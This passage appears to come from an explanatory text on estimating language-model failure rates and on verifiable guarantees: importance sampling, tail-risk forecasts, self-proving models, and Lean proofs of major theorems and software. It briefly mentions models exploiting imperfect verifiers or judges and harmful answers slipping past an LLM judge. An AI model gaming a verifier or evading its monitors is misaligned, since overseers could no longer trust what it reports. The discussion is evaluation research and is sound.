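Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of answers with *importance sampling*. They draw answers from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, and correct for the alteration by weighting each bad answer by

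$$\frac{\text{its probability under the original model}}{\text{its probability under the altered copy}}$$

The weighted average over all the answers is an unbiased estimate of the original model's failure probability, provided the copy can produce every answer the original can. Suppose the copy fails on 20% of attempts, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to give each of those bad answers. The estimate is then $0.2/2{,}000$, or one in 10,000, and 500 draws would include about 100 failures. In practice the weights vary widely between answers, so the gain is smaller. On several small open models, Angell and colleagues matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of around $10^{-4}$ from 500 answers.

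Their measurements show that testing one answer per query can miss many failures. They gave the models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always gave its likeliest answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests led to at least one harmful answer. Repeated sampling can also change how models rank. Llama-3.1-8B looked about as safe as Qwen2.5-7B on single answers, but failed on more requests after enough repetition.

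Rewording a request can also greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways, keeping the meaning and not trying to trick the model being tested. For one request, the probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%. A measurement on one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when another user asks the same question differently.

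Angell and colleagues then used the measured probabilities to predict the worst case among new queries. If a share $q$ of queries has a failure probability above some threshold, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds it is $1-(1-q)^n$. For $q=0.1\%$ and 1,000 queries, that is 63%. The predictions agreed well with the outcomes, but the test was easy. They split 7,725 rewordings at random, 30% for measurement and 70% for deployment, so nearly every "unseen" query was a rewording of a request that the measurement set also contained, and the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large.

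### What a forecast takes for granted

Both methods assume that the pattern in the test queries continues into the tail beyond them. Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect a regular pattern far enough into the tail, but does not guarantee that ten scores from a test of 1,000 queries already show it, or that it is the Gumbel pattern. Jones and colleagues support the choice of the Gumbel pattern mainly by their results and by analogy with how language models improve with more training.

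A rare type of query can break the pattern. Suppose that one query in 50,000 uses an unusual format that makes the model fail 90% of the time. A test of 900 queries has a 98% chance of including none of these, in which case the ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries and carry no information about the format. A deployment of 90,000 queries has an 83% chance of including at least one. No forecast from the test data can rule out such failures, and the same is true for any region that a sample misses.

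Both methods also assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers adapt to the model, and that users find new applications as models improve. Either change can raise the failure rate even if the number of queries stays the same. The deployments in their experiments were at most a thousand times the size of the test, while a real one may be millions of times the size. Both methods also depend on recognising failures. Angell and colleagues use a language model as the judge, and acknowledge that a capable misbehaving model might produce harmful answers that the judge does not detect.

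These assumptions make a high forecast more useful than a low one. If the line predicts that some query will soon fail half the time, a developer has good reason to fix the model before release, and loses little if the prediction is too pessimistic. A low forecast is weaker evidence, because the test may not have included the kinds of query that are dangerous. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure failure probabilities after release and using real queries to update the forecast. That would show a gradual rise in risk before the first failure, but a new kind of attack could still succeed the first time anyone tries it.

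## Checking each answer instead of trusting an accuracy score

A student asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. The student knows that the model answers 90% of such questions correctly. That figure is an average, like the risk in the PAC guarantee and the coverage of a conformal interval, so the student can't tell from it whether this answer is right. But some answers come with a proof that is much easier to check than to find, and a student who can check the proof doesn't need the accuracy score to judge the answer.

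Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues build a theory on this idea in *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025). They define a *self-proving model* as one that gives an answer and then proves to a checking program that the answer is correct. An earlier version was titled *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024).

### Two guarantees of different kinds

The framework is that of *interactive proofs*, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in 1985. It has two parties, an untrusted *prover* and a *verifier*. The verifier is a program that receives a question $x$ and a claimed answer $y$, may put queries to the prover over several rounds, and then accepts or rejects. Write $y^*(x)$ for the correct answer. The verifier must have two properties:

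- *Completeness*: there is an honest prover with which the verifier accepts $y^*(x)$ with probability 1, for every $x$.
- *Soundness*: for every $x$, every wrong answer $y\ne y^*(x)$ and every prover, the verifier accepts with probability at most $s$, the *soundness error*.

Soundness holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power and access to the verifier's code. The verifier must also do less work than the honest prover, since otherwise it could compute the answer itself. People write the verifier by hand and prove its soundness mathematically, so its guarantee does not depend on a sample.

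The model $f$ plays the part of the prover. Its *verifiability* is the probability that it gives an answer and gets the verifier to accept it:

$$\Pr_{x\sim P,\;y\sim f(x)}\big(V\text{ accepts }y\big)\ge\beta$$

This guarantee is an average over questions from $P$, because the model learned from examples and may fail on any particular question. Soundness, unlike the PAC guarantee, holds for every $x$. If the questions change after training, the model may prove far fewer of its answers, but the verifier rejects wrong answers as reliably as before.

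Verifiability also implies ordinary accuracy. The verifier accepts either a correct answer or a wrong one, and it accepts a wrong one with probability at most $s$, so

$$\beta\le\Pr(\text{accepted and correct})+\Pr(\text{accepted and wrong})\le\Pr(\text{correct})+s$$

The model is therefore correct with probability at least $\beta-s$, which is 95% when $\beta=96\%$ and $s=1\%$. The converse does not hold, because a model can be right every time without ever producing a valid proof.

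The soundness error is not the probability that an accepted answer is wrong. Suppose that on some hard topic a model is wrong 99% of the time and proves its answer whenever it is right. With a soundness error of $s=1\%$, the verifier may accept wrong answers to 0.99% of the questions and correct answers to 1%, so almost half of the accepted answers may be wrong.

Repeating the check with fresh random choices solves this problem. Suppose a model multiplies two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices $A$ and $B$ and outputs $C$. A verifier can pick a random vector $r$ of zeros and ones and test whether $A(Br)=Cr$. If an entry of $C$ is wrong, at most one of the two possible values of the matching coordinate of $r$ makes the two sides agree, so a wrong $C$ passes with probability at most 1/2. Each test takes about three million multiplications, compared with a billion for ordinary matrix multiplication. Twenty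 independent tests reduce $s$ to about one in a million and still take far fewer multiplications.

### Proving a greatest common divisor

Amit and colleagues tested their theory on the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. Suppose the model claims that 53 is the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159. The proof consists of three equations:

$$212=4\cdot53,\qquad159=3\cdot53,\qquad212-159=53$$

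53 divides both 212 (4 × 53) and 159 (3 × 53). No larger number does, because any number that divides both also divides their difference, which is 53.

In general, the model sends two integers $z_0$ and $z_1$, called Bézout coefficients. In this example they are 1 and −1. The verifier accepts $y$ if it divides both inputs $x_0$ and $x_1$ and equals $z_0x_0+z_1x_1$. A claim of 51 fails because 212 divided by 51 leaves a remainder of 8. A claim of 1 passes the division test, but every combination $212z_0+159z_1$ is a multiple of 53, so no coefficients produce 1. This verifier never accepts a wrong answer, so $s=0$. It needs only two multiplications, an addition and two divisions.

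A correct answer can be easier to find than its proof. In the lecture *Self-Proving Models*, Paradise (2026) uses the numbers 92 and 78. Their greatest common divisor, 2, is easy to guess, but the proof requires finding coefficients such as −11 and 13, which satisfy −11 × 92 + 13 × 78 = 2.

### Two ways to train a self-proving model

The first method, *Transcript Learning*, trains the model on transcripts of successful proofs. Each transcript contains the answer, the verifier's queries and an honest prover's replies. The model learns to reproduce these transcripts one token (a short piece of text) at a time, which raises the probability that its transcript matches the honest one. Since the verifier accepts every matching transcript, this probability is a lower bound on verifiability.

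Amit and colleagues prove that the method reaches an expected verifiability of $1-\varepsilon$ after a number of examples proportional to $C^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $C$ is the number of tokens in the proof, so proofs twice as long require four times as many examples. The theorem assumes that the matching probability is a concave function of the model's parameters, which is generally false for neural networks. They also show that Transcript Learning is a form of risk minimisation in which the loss is the probability of a mismatch. Training therefore still improves an average, and the protection against wrong answers comes entirely from the verifier.

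When an honest prover would be too slow to run, one can choose the proof first and build the question around it. For example, factoring $p-1$ for a given large prime $p$ is hard, but it is easy to multiply some chosen factors, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. However, the model may learn patterns specific to this construction instead of a general skill.

*Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback* (RLVF) needs no honest prover:

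1. The model answers a question and attempts a proof.
2. The verifier accepts or rejects it.
3. If the verifier accepts, training makes that transcript more likely. Otherwise nothing changes.

On average, these updates follow the gradient of verifiability. But a model whose proofs never pass learns nothing, so Amit and colleagues use Transcript Learning to produce the starting model.

They trained a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000, drawn so that small numbers were more common, and tested it on 1,000 new pairs:

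| Training | Correct answers | Proved answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Learning to prove answers lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. After plain Transcript Learning, the verifier rejected 39.7% of the answers, although only 1.2% were wrong. About 97% of the rejected answers were therefore correct, so a rejection was poor evidence of an error.

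The single RLVF run took more than a month on one graphics processor. It started from a model whose verifiability the paper gives as 40% in one place and 48% in another. The best method put some steps of Euclid's algorithm, which computes the coefficients, before each proof in the training data, and each run took about 75 minutes. These models also proved answers for some pairs that need more steps than the training examples showed, so they had learned to do more than carry out the steps they were shown.

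Other developers have since applied RLVF to large language models under the name reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Paradise points out that the verifiers in that work have rarely been provably sound. With an unsound verifier, training also rewards wrong answers that happen to pass, and acceptance doesn't guarantee to a user that an answer is correct.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

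The methods of Amit and colleagues require a separate model for each task. A general proof language avoids this because the input includes the statement to be proved, and one checker works for every statement. In Lean, which is such a language, a fairly small program called the *kernel* checks each step of a proof, so nobody has to trust the proof's author. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs one of the best uses of language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

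In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented a complete Lean proof of that theorem, which the company's model Claude had written in 11 days. It has 13 million lines, but mathematicians already knew the theorem to be true. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who worked with Claude, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. This proof has 17 million lines. The next day the Lean community certified it as correct, for reasons set out in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

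1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts have examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem at the end of the code is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. Several independently written checkers accept the proof. Two of them come with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one, assuming standard set theory.

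The fourth check guards against errors in the verifier itself. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent checker checked the full proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland also confirmed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because Lean lets an author add axioms, so someone could "prove" the hypothesis by assuming it.

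The first and third checks concern the statement, which a proof checker alone cannot judge. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from a known family, lie on one vertical line. A version that covered only zeros to the right of the region where zeros can occur would be trivially true, because there are none there. The statement used here is older than the proof, so nobody could have shaped it to suit Alpöge's argument. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added it to Mathlib.

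These checks justify confidence in this proof regardless of Claude's success rate on other problems, but they don't show whether Claude could prove the next conjecture.

### Proofs about software

A proof can also cover every input to a program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests software by *fuzzing*, or running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs.

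Fuzzing tests only a sample of inputs, so it can miss a small region where the program fails. The project turned existing fuzz tests into formal statements about all inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that each of 239 test programs exits normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 MB. There are more than $10^{150{,}000{,}000}$ such inputs, so testing could never cover a noticeable share of them.

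OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. They cover the compiled machine code, so they would also catch an error that the compiler introduced. While attempting the proofs, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

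The guarantee covers only the parts of each library that the test programs use, so it does not show that the libraries are secure as a whole. It also applies to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, and a real machine may differ from that model. It rules out only crashes, so an image decoder that turned every photograph upside down would still satisfy it.

### When the specification is wrong

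A verifier checks an answer against a formal specification, which may not express what the user wants. In *log who watches the watchers*, kirancodes quotes the main theorem about a compression library written in Lean: compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original. This property is useful, but a "compressor" that left every file unchanged would also have it. The theorem also does not cover how the library handles a damaged or malicious file that its own compressor did not produce.

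Language models can make such gaps more common when they write the specification as well as the proof. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) examines code in Dafny, a language in which programmers state what each piece of code guarantees and a tool tries to prove it. If the code includes no guarantee, the tool may have nothing meaningful to prove and still report success. The paper proposes an automatic check that at least one guarantee refers to the separate specification. A specification that is true of every input still passes, so a person has to judge whether it captures the requirement.

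A specification can also leave out cases. In an example from *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for code with proofs, the model o4-mini had to state which inputs a program should handle. Its condition required a number $k$ to be smaller than the number of distinct elements in a list, but $k$ could also equal that number. A program proved correct under this condition could do anything when the two are equal.

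Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and models of the environment. They work for a company that sells verification, but a comparison with the Riemann hypothesis supports their point. Experts could carefully vet the one short statement of that conjecture, whereas a company with thousands of programs needs a specification for each, and often nobody has written down what the program should do.

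### Rejected answers and tasks without a verifier

Even with a perfect specification, a user whose answer fails the check has no answer to rely on. Amit and colleagues suggest generating another answer or finding a better model. How much retrying helps depends on whether the model fails on the same questions each time. If a model with 60.3% verifiability had an independent 60.3% chance of proving its answer correct on each attempt at any question, it would succeed on about 94% of questions within three attempts. If it always failed on the same 39.7% of questions, retrying would not help.

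Verifiability is an average, so a model that proves 96% of its answers may never prove one for a group that asks 4% of the questions. Soundness protects that group from accepting wrong answers, but the model is still useless to them. This may be a minor nuisance for a student, but a controller that must act within a second needs a safe fallback.

Many tasks have no verifier. In theory, interactive proofs exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, but the correct answer must have a formal definition. The hospital's ten measurements may not determine whether the patient has a disease, and if they don't, no proof based on them can be sound. The same is true of a forecast that a defendant will reoffend, and there is no agreed formal definition of a helpful reply.

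A developer could train a second model to judge such answers, but the judge would also be reliable only on average, and a model trained to satisfy it may find the cases the judge gets wrong. Paradise lists as an open research question whether soundness that holds only on average could give a useful guarantee or would lead to models that exploit the verifier.

When only an average is available, interactive proofs can still make it less work to confirm. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies an auditor who checks a company's claim about its model's accuracy. Ignoring constant factors, the auditor has to collect about 10,000 cases to confirm the claim to within one percentage point, but needs to evaluate only about 100 of them. The company evaluates the rest, and the protocol is likely to expose a false claim. For the hospital, this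 could greatly reduce the number of diagnoses that an outside doctor has to confirm.
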